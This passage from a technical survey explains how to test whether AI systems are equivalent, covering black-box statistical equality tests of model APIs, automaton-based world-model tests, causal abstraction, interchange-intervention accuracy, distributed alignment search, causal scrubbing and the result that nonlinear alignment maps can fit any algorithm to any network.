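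Checking equivalence can be even harder for systems that run for an unlimited number of steps, such as recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry their hidden activations from one step to the next. In *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) compare recurrent language models with probabilistic finite automata, which generate text at random. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU recurrent language model with one hidden layer and every deterministic probabilistic finite automaton, whether the two assign the same probability to every string.

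The proof uses an alphabet with only one letter. At each step, the automaton writes "a" or stops, each with probability 1/2. The network's hidden activations simulate a computer program, and one unit stays at 0 until the program halts. While this unit is 0, the network also gives "a" and stopping equal probabilities. When it becomes 1, the probability of "a" rises to 2/3. The two systems are therefore equivalent exactly when the program never halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

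This construction stores a memory of unlimited size in the digits of an activation. On a real computer, activations have a fixed number of digits, so the network has finitely many states and comparison is possible in principle, though there may be far too many states to list. For networks whose string probabilities sum to 1, Marzouk and de la Higuera also consider the less demanding question of whether any string's probability differs by more than c between the network and the automaton. An algorithm can check each string's probabilities in turn until the strings checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in each system. Each remaining string then has a probability of at most c in both systems, so its two probabilities can't differ by more than c. But if we limit the search to strings up to a given length, the problem is NP-hard, even for networks that store numbers with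 finite precision.

### Testing equality from samples

Many people who use language models can only send prompts to a provider's API and receive text, so they can't inspect the weights. The provider may have quantized the weights (stored them with fewer digits) to save money, or added a watermark to the text. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes, which compares samples from the API with samples from a reference copy of the model.

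The test uses a measure of similarity between two completions of the same prompt: the number of positions at which they have the same token. If Y and Y′ are independent completions from the reference model, Z and Z′ are independent completions from the API, and k is this similarity, the distance between the two distributions is

average k(Y, Y′) + average k(Z, Z′) − 2 × average k(Y, Z).

This distance is a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, a standard statistic. Suppose the reference model prints "x" or "y" with equal probability and the API always prints "x". The three averages are 1/2, 1 and 1/2, so the distance is 1/2. The distance is 0 for identical distributions, but estimates from samples vary by chance. To learn how large the estimate gets when nothing has changed, Gao and colleagues drew pairs of samples from the reference model alone 1,000 times. They rejected equality if the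 API's estimate would be rare among these values.

The simulations used 25 prompts, an average of 10 completions per prompt from each model, and completions of up to 50 tokens. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected quantized or watermarked models with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much less likely to detect 16-bit weights used in place of 32-bit ones. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the fine-tuning data were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

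Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints from nine providers, which served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its output differed from that of both the full-precision and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights, and they repeated each test ten times. Eleven endpoints failed. The output of Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the reference as that of a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI's endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses that coauthor Percy Liang co-founded the company.

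A failed test is good evidence that two models differ, but a passed test is much weaker evidence that they are the same. With a limited number of samples, the test misses many changes, as its typical detection rate is 77.4%. The similarity measure also misses some differences however many samples are used. Suppose one model prints "ax" or "by" with equal probability and another prints "ay" or "bx". They never print the same string, but their letter frequencies at each position are the same. All three averages are 1, so the distance is 0. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and chose the measure because those that can separate all distributions may need far more samples.

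*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applies the test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. The models that one service sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave detectably different outputs from the official models on two sets of exam questions. The paper also uses a separate method for identifying models. It warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the evaluated samples. A model that behaves differently on one rare prompt will pass unless the samples include that prompt.

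### Testing a generative model against an automaton

If the other system is a known finite automaton, its states provide a guide to which inputs to compare. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this to test whether models trained on sequences had learned the rules that produced them. In a deterministic automaton, two sequences that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations. If the automaton has no redundant states, two sequences that lead to different states differ in at least one continuation, a fact known as the Myhill–Nerode theorem. Vafa and colleagues turned these facts into two tests:

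- Compression: after two sequences that lead to the same state, does the model accept the same continuations?
- Distinction: after two sequences that lead to different states, does the model accept the continuations that are valid only after one of them, and reject them after the other?

Checking one token at a time can miss such errors. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop disks into seven columns until every column is full. A model that picks columns at random makes an illegal move only when it picks a full one. With 1,000 rows, its moves are legal in more than 99% of states, although it keeps no record of the board. A model that rarely makes an error on the next token may therefore have learned almost none of the rules, although one that never makes an error has learned them all.

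The main experiment used Manhattan's street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and some from random walks. The state was the current intersection and the destination. For the distinction measure, recall is the share of true differences that the model reproduces, and precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

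| Measure | Shortest routes | Altered lengths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next turn is legal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Intersection can be read from activations | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips. But when two different routes led to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, it usually accepted different continuations after each. A linear readout could recover the current intersection from the model's activations 91% of the time, so this information was not enough to make its directions consistent.

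The compression test counts a pair of routes as a success only if the model accepts exactly the same continuations after both. The model accepts a turn if it assigns that turn a probability above 1%, so the pair fails if a turn has probability 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. A model can also pass despite differences in probability that don't cross this threshold, so passing doesn't establish behavioural equivalence.

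Two further results suggest that strict scoring does not fully explain the low scores. Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's directions and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. When they instead added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to the real one. They also forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 66%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 6%. The random-walk model still completed 51% of its routes when the chance was 75%.

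Training data made a similar difference in the board game Othello, where a model trained on synthetic games did well on both tests and one trained on championship games did poorly. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models of the time on puzzles about who sits where. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the full seating order. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, so its compression precision was 0.21.

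## Matching under interventions on internal variables

Causal abstraction is a theory of how a detailed causal model relates to a simpler one. It uses one rule to translate states and a corresponding rule to translate interventions. When the detailed model is a neural network, the simpler one is often a short algorithm that a researcher suspects the network has learned.

### Intervene and translate, in either order

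The first section's network for finding the larger of two positive numbers outputs half the sum of three hidden units: y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1) and y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2). A simpler model of the same task computes the gap G = |x1 − x2| and the total T = x1 + x2, and outputs (G + T)/2. Three things connect the two:

1. A state map, τ, turns a full list of the network's values into a full list of the model's values. Here τ keeps the inputs and the output, uses y3 as T, and uses y1 + y2 as G.
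2. An intervention map, ω, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the model. Overwriting y1 and y2 with a and b becomes "set G to a + b".
3. A condition ties the maps together. For every permitted intervention i, applying i to the network and translating the resulting state with τ must give the state that the model reaches under ω(i).

Suppose the input is (5, 3) and we overwrite y1 and y2 with 0 and 4. Since y3 is still 8, the network outputs 6, and τ translates its state into G = 4, T = 8 and output 6. If we translate the intervention first, we set G to 4 in the model, which outputs (4 + 8)/2 = 6. Both routes give (a + b + x1 + x2)/2 when we overwrite y1 and y2 with any values a and b.

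A more natural description of the task fails this condition. It is a model with a variable C that records which input is larger, and it outputs the input that C indicates. The model is right on every input, and Geiger and colleagues present it as an abstraction of this network. But on the input (3, 5), y1 and y2 are 0 and 2, which translate into "the second input is larger". If we copy these two activations into a run on (5, 3), the network outputs (0 + 2 + 8)/2 = 5. With C set to "the second input is larger", the model outputs 3. The model matches the network's behaviour but misdescribes its mechanism, because the network uses only the size of the gap between the inputs, not its direction.

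### Tightening the definition

*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) calls a simpler model that meets the condition an exact transformation of the detailed one. Its version of the condition compares probability distributions, so it also covers noisy systems. The paper's example of a failure is total cholesterol, which researchers once treated as a cause of heart disease. Trials that raised it through diet gave conflicting results. The total adds up LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. Two diets can therefore raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so no model that contains only the total can predict both.

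Exact transformation also puts two requirements on ω. Every intervention on the simpler model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model. And if one intervention extends another, as removing two light bulbs extends removing one, then its translation must extend or equal the other's translation. If a second model is an exact transformation of the first, and a third is an exact transformation of the second, then the third is also an exact transformation of the first.

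*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) shows that some pairs of models satisfy this definition despite having little in common. Suppose X2 copies X1 in one model, while X1 and X2 have separate external causes in another. Experimenters may set only X1 in the first model, and in the second they may only set both variables to the same value. If τ leaves every state unchanged and ω maps "set X1 to 1" to "set both to 1", each permitted intervention has the same result as its counterpart in the other model. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, even though X1 causes X2 in only one of them.

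Beckers and Halpern close this loophole by deriving the intervention map from the state map τ. To translate an intervention, we take every state in which the variables it sets have the chosen values, and apply τ to each. If the results are exactly the states in which certain variables of the simpler model have certain values, the translated intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the intervention has no translation. In the copying example, τ leaves every state unchanged, so "set X1 to 1" can only translate into itself.

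With this derived map, Beckers and Halpern define three increasingly strict relations:

- In a τ-abstraction, the condition holds for a chosen set of interventions, whatever values the external causes take, and τ reaches every state of the simpler model.
- In a strong τ-abstraction, the condition holds for every intervention that has a translation, and these translations include every possible intervention on the simpler model.
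- In a constructive abstraction, τ also works group by group. It divides the detailed variables into separate groups, computes each variable of the simpler model from one group, and may ignore a leftover group.

The model with G and T has the right groups, since G comes from y1 and y2, and T from y3. But it isn't a strong abstraction. If we overwrite only y1 with 0, y2 could still have any value, and so could G, so the derived translation is "do nothing". Yet the intervention lowers the network's output on (5, 3) from 5 to 4. Beckers and Halpern find the same problem when they summarise a falling object's mass, speed and height by its kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass changes both energies, but it translates into "do nothing" because every combination of energies is still possible.

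They fix this by permitting only interventions that set mass, speed and height together. Likewise, the model with G and T is a τ-abstraction if experimenters always overwrite y1 and y2 together. Such a match guarantees nothing about changes to a single unit in a group. Prabhakar's merged neurons have the same limitation.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls constructive abstraction the strongest notion in Beckers and Halpern's paper and particularly useful for AI models. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) applies it to networks and notes that the maps for the separate groups fully determine τ. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of strong abstractions that are not constructive, which any such conditions would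 have to exclude.

The group structure also helps when a match is only approximate. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) proves that if τ is constructive and the two models' permitted interventions are compatible, then the simpler model is an exact abstraction of some detailed model similar to the original. We can then treat the whole error as a difference between the two detailed models.

### Quantities spread over many units

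Assigning each quantity its own group of units works poorly for neural networks, because one unit often helps to encode several quantities, just as mass contributes to both kinetic and potential energy. Overwriting that unit disturbs all those quantities. The general theory of Geiger and colleagues therefore allows interventions that modify the function computing a variable, as well as ordinary interventions, which replace that function with a constant.

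For example, suppose a variable holds the number 472. The intervention "set the tens digit to 3" changes it to 432, and would change 589 to 539. Setting the variable to a constant can't do this, because the result depends on the value the variable would otherwise have had. But digit interventions follow the same two rules as ordinary ones. The order doesn't matter when they set different digits, and a later one overrides an earlier one on the same digit. Geiger and colleagues prove that a set of interventions with this structure behaves like ordinary interventions on a new set of variables, which here are the digits. "Negate the value" lacks this structure, because doing it twice restores the original value, whereas repeating an ordinary intervention has no further effect.

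Rotating the coordinates of a layer also gives new variables. In another of their examples, a network stores two bits, x1 and x2, as activations tilted by 20 degrees:

y1 = 0.94x1 + 0.34x2 and y2 = −0.34x1 + 0.94x2.

The bits (1, 0) give the activations (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) gives (0.34, 0.94). If we copy only y1 from the second pair of activations into the first, we get (0.34, −0.34). Rotated back, this is about (0.44, −0.20), which isn't a pair of bits. To change only x1, we rotate the original activations back to (1, 0), replace the first coordinate with 0, and rotate the result forward.

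### Interchange interventions and their score

The condition covers every permitted intervention, and specifying τ for a large network by hand would take a lot of work. An interchange intervention avoids this by using values from the systems' own computations. It requires a network, a simpler model, a claim about which network units correspond to which model variable, and two inputs, called the base and the source.

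1. Run both systems on the source and record the chosen units and the corresponding variable.
2. Run both systems on the base, but overwrite the units and the variable with the recorded values.
3. Check whether the two outputs agree.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the outputs agree. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA is behavioural accuracy. In practice, researchers estimate IIA from a sample of swaps.

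Geiger and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a task with two pairs of shapes, where the answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal. The simple algorithm first checks each pair, then compares the two results. Suppose the base is triangle, triangle, triangle, square, for which the answer is "false" because only the first pair is equal. The source is square, triangle, triangle, triangle, whose first pair is unequal. Copying the result for the first pair from the source makes both results "unequal", so the algorithm now outputs "true". With three kinds of shape there are 81 inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of base and source, or 531,441 if each pair's result comes from its own source. Geiger and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to follow the algorithm, and they confirmed in code that the two match on all of these swaps.

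The parity systems from the first section show how the score can separate systems with identical outputs. We treat A (h = x1 XOR x2, output h XOR x3) as the network and B (h = x2 XOR x3, output x1 XOR h) as the simpler model, and match h with h. With the base (0, 0, 0), four sources give the following results:

| Source | h copied in A | Output of A | h copied in B | Output of B | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
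| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

In general, if the base is (x1, x2, x3) and the source is (s1, s2, s3), A outputs s1 XOR s2 XOR x3 and B outputs x1 XOR s2 XOR s3. These outputs are equal exactly when the first and third bits both change between base and source, or both stay the same. This happens for 32 of the 64 possible combinations, so IIA is 50%, although behavioural accuracy is 100%. Since the output is a single bit, random guessing would also average 50%.

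IIA depends on which swaps we sample. If we exclude swaps in which the base and the source are identical, IIA falls to 24 out of 56, or 43%. If the source always differs from the base in exactly one bit, chosen at random, IIA is 33%, because the outputs agree only when that bit is x2. If x1 and x3 are always equal in the available data, IIA is 100%.

Even a perfect IIA score doesn't prove that the simpler model is an abstraction, because IIA compares only outputs. System C from the first section computes h = x1 XOR x2 but doesn't use it. Suppose the simpler model computes k = x1 AND x2, doesn't use it either, and outputs the parity of the three bits. If we match h with k, no swap changes either output, so IIA is 100%. But h is 0 both when x1 and x2 are 0 and when they are 1, while k is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second, so no state map can turn h into k.

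Tests that change one variable at a time can also miss errors in an explanation. Suppose a network makes three copies of a computation and outputs the majority result. Replacing one copy never changes the output, so an explanation in which none of the copies matters passes every test that replaces only one, but it fails when we replace two together.

### Searching for the right directions

An interchange intervention requires the researcher to have already chosen the units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead looks for directions in a layer that play the role of a variable. In DAS, as described in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), the researcher supplies a trained network, a layer, a simpler causal model, and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy. Each training example consists of a base,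 a source, and the output the simpler model gives after the swap.

Let h_b and h_s be the layer's activations on the base and the source. DAS multiplies both by an invertible matrix W, copies the chosen coordinates from the source, and converts the result back:

h_new = W⁻¹[(I − P)W h_b + P W h_s].

Here I is the identity matrix, and P is a matrix that keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to 0. The network finishes its run with h_new in place of h_b. Training then adjusts W to make the network more likely to give the simpler model's answer, while the network's weights stay fixed. The trained W identifies the directions, and the IIA score is computed on swaps that the training didn't use.

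A rotation by −20 degrees would be a solution for the tilted bits. Geiger and colleagues report that DAS also worked for a network trained on the shapes task, where it was unclear from the weights whether the network followed the simple algorithm. DAS found a rotation of a hidden layer under which the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

DAS searches for the map that makes the simpler model fit best, so a high score is weaker evidence than the same score for a map chosen in advance. The evidence would be weaker still if DAS were not restricted to linear maps, because a flexible enough nonlinear map can make almost any algorithm fit.

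### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, developed another test called causal scrubbing. It uses the simpler model to decide which changes to the network shouldn't affect its output. If, according to that model, a unit carries only a certain quantity, replacing the unit's activation with its value on another input where that quantity is the same shouldn't change the output.

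We can use this idea to test the claim that A's h carries the quantity that B calls h, which is x2 XOR x3. This quantity is 0 on the base (1, 0, 0) and on (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). A's h is 1 on the base and 0, 1 and 0 on the other three inputs. If we replace A's h on the base with its value on one of these four inputs, drawn at random, and leave the rest of A's computation unchanged, the output changes half the time.

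In a comparison of causal scrubbing with IIA, a researcher posting on the Alignment Forum as Erik explains that scrubbing can miss such errors because it compares average outputs over all inputs. A's outputs average 1/2 both before and after the replacement, so the claim passes. But researchers usually apply scrubbing to a network's loss, which measures its error on each input. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the average loss rises from 0 to 1/2 and the claim fails.

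The full algorithm also copies parts of the network so that each path from input to output has its own version of every unit on it and can receive a different input. In a network with the paths A–B–D, A–B–C–D and A–C–D, ordinary swaps can mix at most two inputs at D, while swaps in the copied network can mix three. The copying can expose errors that ordinary swaps miss, but the running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

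Erik also includes a third method, locally consistent abstraction, which Erik had proposed earlier. It learns an explicit map from activations to the model's values and checks each computation only one step ahead. The methods differ on several kinds of faulty or incomplete explanation:

| Explanation | IIA | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an invented mechanism that doesn't affect the output | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
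| Mentions only one of two identical circuits whose results the network averages | Rejects | Rejects | Often accepts | Rejects |
| Claims that every unit simply stores all its inputs | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Makes errors that cancel on average | Rejects | Can accept | Rejects | Rejects |

The claim that every unit stores all its inputs passes scrubbing untested, because it does not imply that any replacement should be harmless. A commenter on the post replied that this limitation isn't fundamental and scrubbing could be extended to changes that do alter the model's values. The commenter also saw the copied paths mainly as a way to state more precise hypotheses, for example that one component matters only through its effect on another.

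According to Erik, any explanation that passes full causal abstraction also passes IIA and the local check, but it may fail scrubbing because of the extra mixing. Small errors also affect the methods differently. Suppose a network simulates a double pendulum, a chaotic system, with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation is the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. The error at each step is tiny, so the explanation does well on the local check. But over a long run these errors grow until the final outputs are unrelated, so the explanation fails both IIA and scrubbing.

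### From abstraction to equivalence

Abstraction runs in one direction, from the detailed model to the simple one. The model with G and T is an abstraction of the network that computes the larger number, but not the reverse, because G doesn't determine y1 and y2. Beckers and Halpern require this asymmetry. In their view, two different models should not each count as a higher-level description of the other. The exception is a one-to-one map, such as a rotation, which loses no information. Geiger and colleagues regard two models connected by such a map as equivalent descriptions of the same causal system.

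Two networks can still be equivalent relative to a third model if that model is an abstraction of both, but the claim has to specify the model. Systems A and B, like any two systems that compute the parity of three inputs, both abstract to a model with three inputs, one output and no internal variables. Sharing this abstraction amounts to behavioural equivalence. A claim about their internals needs a shared model with internal variables, and B's algorithm can't be that model if h in A has to match h in B.

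The shared model also has to stay the same from one comparison to the next. Consider three networks that compute the parity of four bits:

- Network P computes x1 XOR x2 in a hidden unit and combines it with x3 and x4.
- Network Q computes x3 XOR x4 in a hidden unit and combines it with x1 and x2.
- Network R computes both of these values and combines them.

P and R share a model with the variable x1 XOR x2, and Q and R share one with x3 XOR x4. But if we match only these hidden units, P and Q share nothing beyond their inputs and outputs. So the relation "shares some internal variable with" isn't transitive, and therefore isn't an equivalence relation. The relation "both abstract to this particular model" is transitive.

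### Activations that no input produces

An experimenter could set a unit to any number, including numbers it never takes in normal operation. Geiger and colleagues restrict their interchange tests to values that some input produces, and leave the state map undefined for other values. This rules out abnormal settings of a single group of units, but a combination of normal values can still be abnormal. In the example of the tilted bits, some input produces y1 = 0.34 and another produces y2 = −0.34, but no input produces both.

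Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates between normal states will eventually produce a state outside the normal range, unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. For example, suppose the normal states of two units fill a disc of radius r. Combining the first coordinate of the point at the disc's right edge with the second coordinate of the point at its top edge gives a point r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. They also tested three common techniques: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and a version of DAS. In each case, the altered states differed from normal states more than normal states differed from each other.

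The objection is that such a test may trigger a mechanism that the network never uses in normal operation. Grant and colleagues construct an example. Their network has a layer that holds four numbers, h1 to h4, and the network classifies a state as "A" if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. Inputs of class A produce the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The third unit computes ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), which is 0 for all four states.

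The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the B state (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which the network classifies as A. The first two units, which normally recognise A, both have activation 0 for this state. The third unit alone produces the answer, with an activation of 0.5. An experimenter might wrongly conclude from the classification that the network normally uses the added vector to recognise A.

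Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears if they first move the altered state to the nearest mixture of normal A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network no longer classifies as A. This mixture is halfway between the two normal A states, and no input produces it either. The correction confirms that the third unit caused the change, but does not show how the network would treat a normal state with the intended content.

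An altered state can also look harmless until another variable changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third class, C, and a number v from the context. After the same intervention, the network answers A when v is below 0.75 and C when v is above 0.75. Without the intervention, none of the four normal states leads to C unless v exceeds 1.25. An experimenter who tested only values of v below 0.75 would miss the difference.

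Whether an abnormal state invalidates a test depends on the claim being tested, and Grant and colleagues do not conclude that every such state does. If later layers respond only to a quantity's sign, changing its size does not affect the output, even if the new combination never occurs naturally. And someone who claims that a direction has no effect can test this only by changing it. Erik similarly argues that testing the wider effects of interventions makes sense for people who plan to edit activations, but is less clearly the right test for people who only want to predict a network's behaviour on new inputs.

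Another response is to keep the altered states closer to normal ones. Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS for the distance between each altered state and the average of normal states that have the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to the normal range without lowering IIA. On a small synthetic task, they trained DAS on the penalty alone, applied only to the relevant directions. A measure of the distance between altered and normal states fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%.

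The penalty also helped when Grant and colleagues found directions using some of the synthetic classes and tested them on others. Across these runs, directions that produced more abnormal states during training tended to have lower IIA on the new classes. So two sets of directions can have almost the same IIA on the swaps used to find them but differ in how well they work elsewhere. Even a small departure from the normal range can activate a normally inactive mechanism, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones.

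## How free the map between internal variables may be

If researchers can choose any map between a network's variables and those of a simpler model, they may be able to make almost any network fit almost any model. Philosophers encountered this problem long before anyone edited a neural network's activations, when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation.

### A rock that computes parity

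In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton. In *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, Shagrir pairs this with John Searle's similar claim that the wall behind him implements the word processor WordStar. If Putnam is right, a human and a rock have the same functional organisation, so functional organisation can't be what gives the human a mind.

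The two-state parity machine shows how such an argument works. As it reads the bits 1, 0, 1, it goes through the states "even", "odd", "odd", "even". Over the same period, a rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states, r0 to r3. If we map r0 and r3 to "even", and r1 and r2 to "odd", the rock goes through the same states as the machine, in the same order. As long as the rock never repeats a physical state, we can construct a map like this for any automaton and any number of steps.

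In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) answers that Putnam's argument fails, but that it shows we need a better account of implementation. On his account, the match must also cover transitions that did not happen. If the second bit had been 1, the parity machine would have gone from "odd" to "even". The map from the rock labels only what did happen, so nothing about the rock corresponds to that transition.

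Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, namely that over a finite stretch of time, every open system implements the sequence of states an automaton goes through as it runs a program. The rock's four states are such a sequence. The claim therefore matters only if transitions that never happen are irrelevant, as Bishop argues against Chalmers.

Requiring those transitions still allows trivial matches. A device that only logs the bits it reads matches the parity machine if we map each log to the state that machine reaches after reading the same bits. The log 101 maps to "even". If the next bit is 1, the log becomes 1011, which maps to "odd", and the parity machine also moves from "even" to "odd". The match holds for every sequence the device could read, but the map, not the device, computes the parity. With a different map, the same device would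 match any other automaton that reads bits.

Chalmers's second requirement rules out this device. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) explains that he describes a computation by an automaton whose state is a list of values. Each value needs its own part of the physical system, and the parts must affect each other as the values do. The parity machine that stores two bits cycles through 00, 01, 11 and 10 as it reads 1s. We could give the device two copies of its log and read one bit from each, and both readings would be correct in normal operation. But if the parity machine is in state 00 and we set its second bit to 1, the next 1 it reads changes the first bit. Editing the device's second log never affects its first log, so the device doesn't match the machine.

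The reply leaves open what counts as a part. Shagrir objects that even on Chalmers's theory, a system can implement several automata at once. Geiger and colleagues also leave this open in their definition of implementation, which lets us first redescribe the system's variables with a one-to-one map called a translation. The algorithm must then be a constructive abstraction of the redescribed system, so each of the algorithm's variables corresponds to its own group of the new variables. Whether a system implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we allow.

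### One layer that runs two algorithms

The parity systems from the first section show how much a translation can change. A computes x1 XOR x2 and combines it with x3, while B computes x2 XOR x3 and combines it with x1. Suppose a network runs B's algorithm and has a layer with three units:

a = x1, b = x2 XOR x3, c = x3.

The network outputs a XOR b, and nothing after this layer reads c. We can describe the same layer with three new coordinates:

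u = a XOR b XOR c, v = c, w = b.

This recoding is one-to-one because we can recover the units as a = u XOR v XOR w, b = w and c = v. When we write u in terms of the inputs, the two copies of x3 cancel and leave x1 XOR x2, which is A's internal variable. The output, a XOR b, equals u XOR v, which is A's formula.

| | Original units | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Internal variable | b = x2 XOR x3 | u = x1 XOR x2 |
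| Combined with | a = x1 | v = x3 |
| Never read | c | w |
| Output on (1, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Output after setting the internal variable to 0 | 1 | 0 |

The results in the last row match those for B and A in the first section. To set u to 0 while keeping v and w fixed, an experimenter overwrites unit a with x2. The output is then x2 XOR x2 XOR x3, which equals x3, just as A copies x3 when its h is 0. Setting v also has the effect that A predicts. So this network has an IIA of 100% for B under one map and 100% for A under another.

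In this example, the eight inputs produce all eight combinations of a, b and c, so every layer state that an intervention can create also occurs without one. The objection that an intervention might trigger a normally inactive mechanism therefore doesn't apply.

The recoding needs the unread unit c. The inputs (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) both give a = 0 and b = 0, but x1 XOR x2 is 0 for the first and 1 for the second, so without c, no map could recover A's variable from the layer. The map can construct a variable that the network never computed because the network carries information it doesn't use.

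*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that, in the theory of causal abstraction, an abstraction of a model carries over to a one-to-one recoding of it. Geiger and colleagues question whether we should accept every such result. They describe a circuit with four inputs in which one unit records whether the first two inputs match, but another computes the answer directly from all four. A translation turns this circuit into an algorithm that compares each pair and then compares the results. But changing the algorithm's result for the first pair requires replacing the functions of two units in the circuit, and one of the new functions has to ignore the first pair. In their view, whether to allow such operations depends on what we want explanations of computation to do.

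### Fitting any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem concerns alignment maps that recode each layer with any one-to-one function, however complicated, and interventions that copy values from other runs. Given any algorithm and any network, a map exists under which the algorithm passes every such test, provided that five assumptions hold:

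1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts, and of images with a fixed number of pixels and colours.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
3. For every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the rest of the network give that answer.
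4. The network is large enough for each variable of the algorithm to have its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the algorithm's answer on every input.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. It first recodes the states that the layer reaches before any intervention on it. There are only countably many of these states, while each coordinate can take any real value. The map can therefore give each state a unique value in every coordinate, so any single coordinate identifies the whole state, including the value of the variable assigned to that coordinate.

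Swapping a coordinate between two different states then creates a combination that the layer doesn't reach by itself, and the map can send this combination wherever the proof requires. Suppose we want a parity network to pass as A, with (0, 0, 0) as the base and (1, 0, 0) as the source. After the swap, the coordinate for h identifies the source and the others identify the base, which determines that h is 1 and x3 is 0, so A outputs 1. The map sends the combination to an unused activation state from which the network also outputs 1. Such a state exists by the third assumption, and Sutter and colleagues show that there are always enough to give each combination its own.

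The map therefore works as a lookup table for the algorithm's answers. The network must preserve the input and be able to give every answer, but it doesn't have to compute the algorithm's variables. Under the theorem's assumptions, any two networks that solve the same task implement all the same algorithms for it, so matching internal responses would be no stricter a test than matching outputs.

Real networks may not meet all the assumptions. A ReLU layer can map different inputs to the same activations, although Sutter and colleagues found no such collisions in the small networks they tested. They prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely keep all inputs distinct if activations have unlimited precision. Some language models may be unable to give certain tokens the highest probability, which would violate the third assumption.

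### Maps that learn the task themselves

A map can exist without being easy to find, so Sutter and colleagues also used DAS to train maps on real networks. They compared three kinds: one that leaves the units as they are, a linear one that can rotate or reflect the layer, and a nonlinear one computed by a reversible neural network. They measured IIA for each map on inputs not used in training.

The first task was a version of the shapes task from the previous section, with vectors in place of shapes. Three-layer networks solved it almost perfectly. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs fitted the early layers well but the third layer much less well. From this, an experimenter might conclude that the network stores the results of the comparisons early and then combines them. With nonlinear maps, however, IIA was close to perfect in every layer. Even in untrained networks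 with random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA in the best of five runs.

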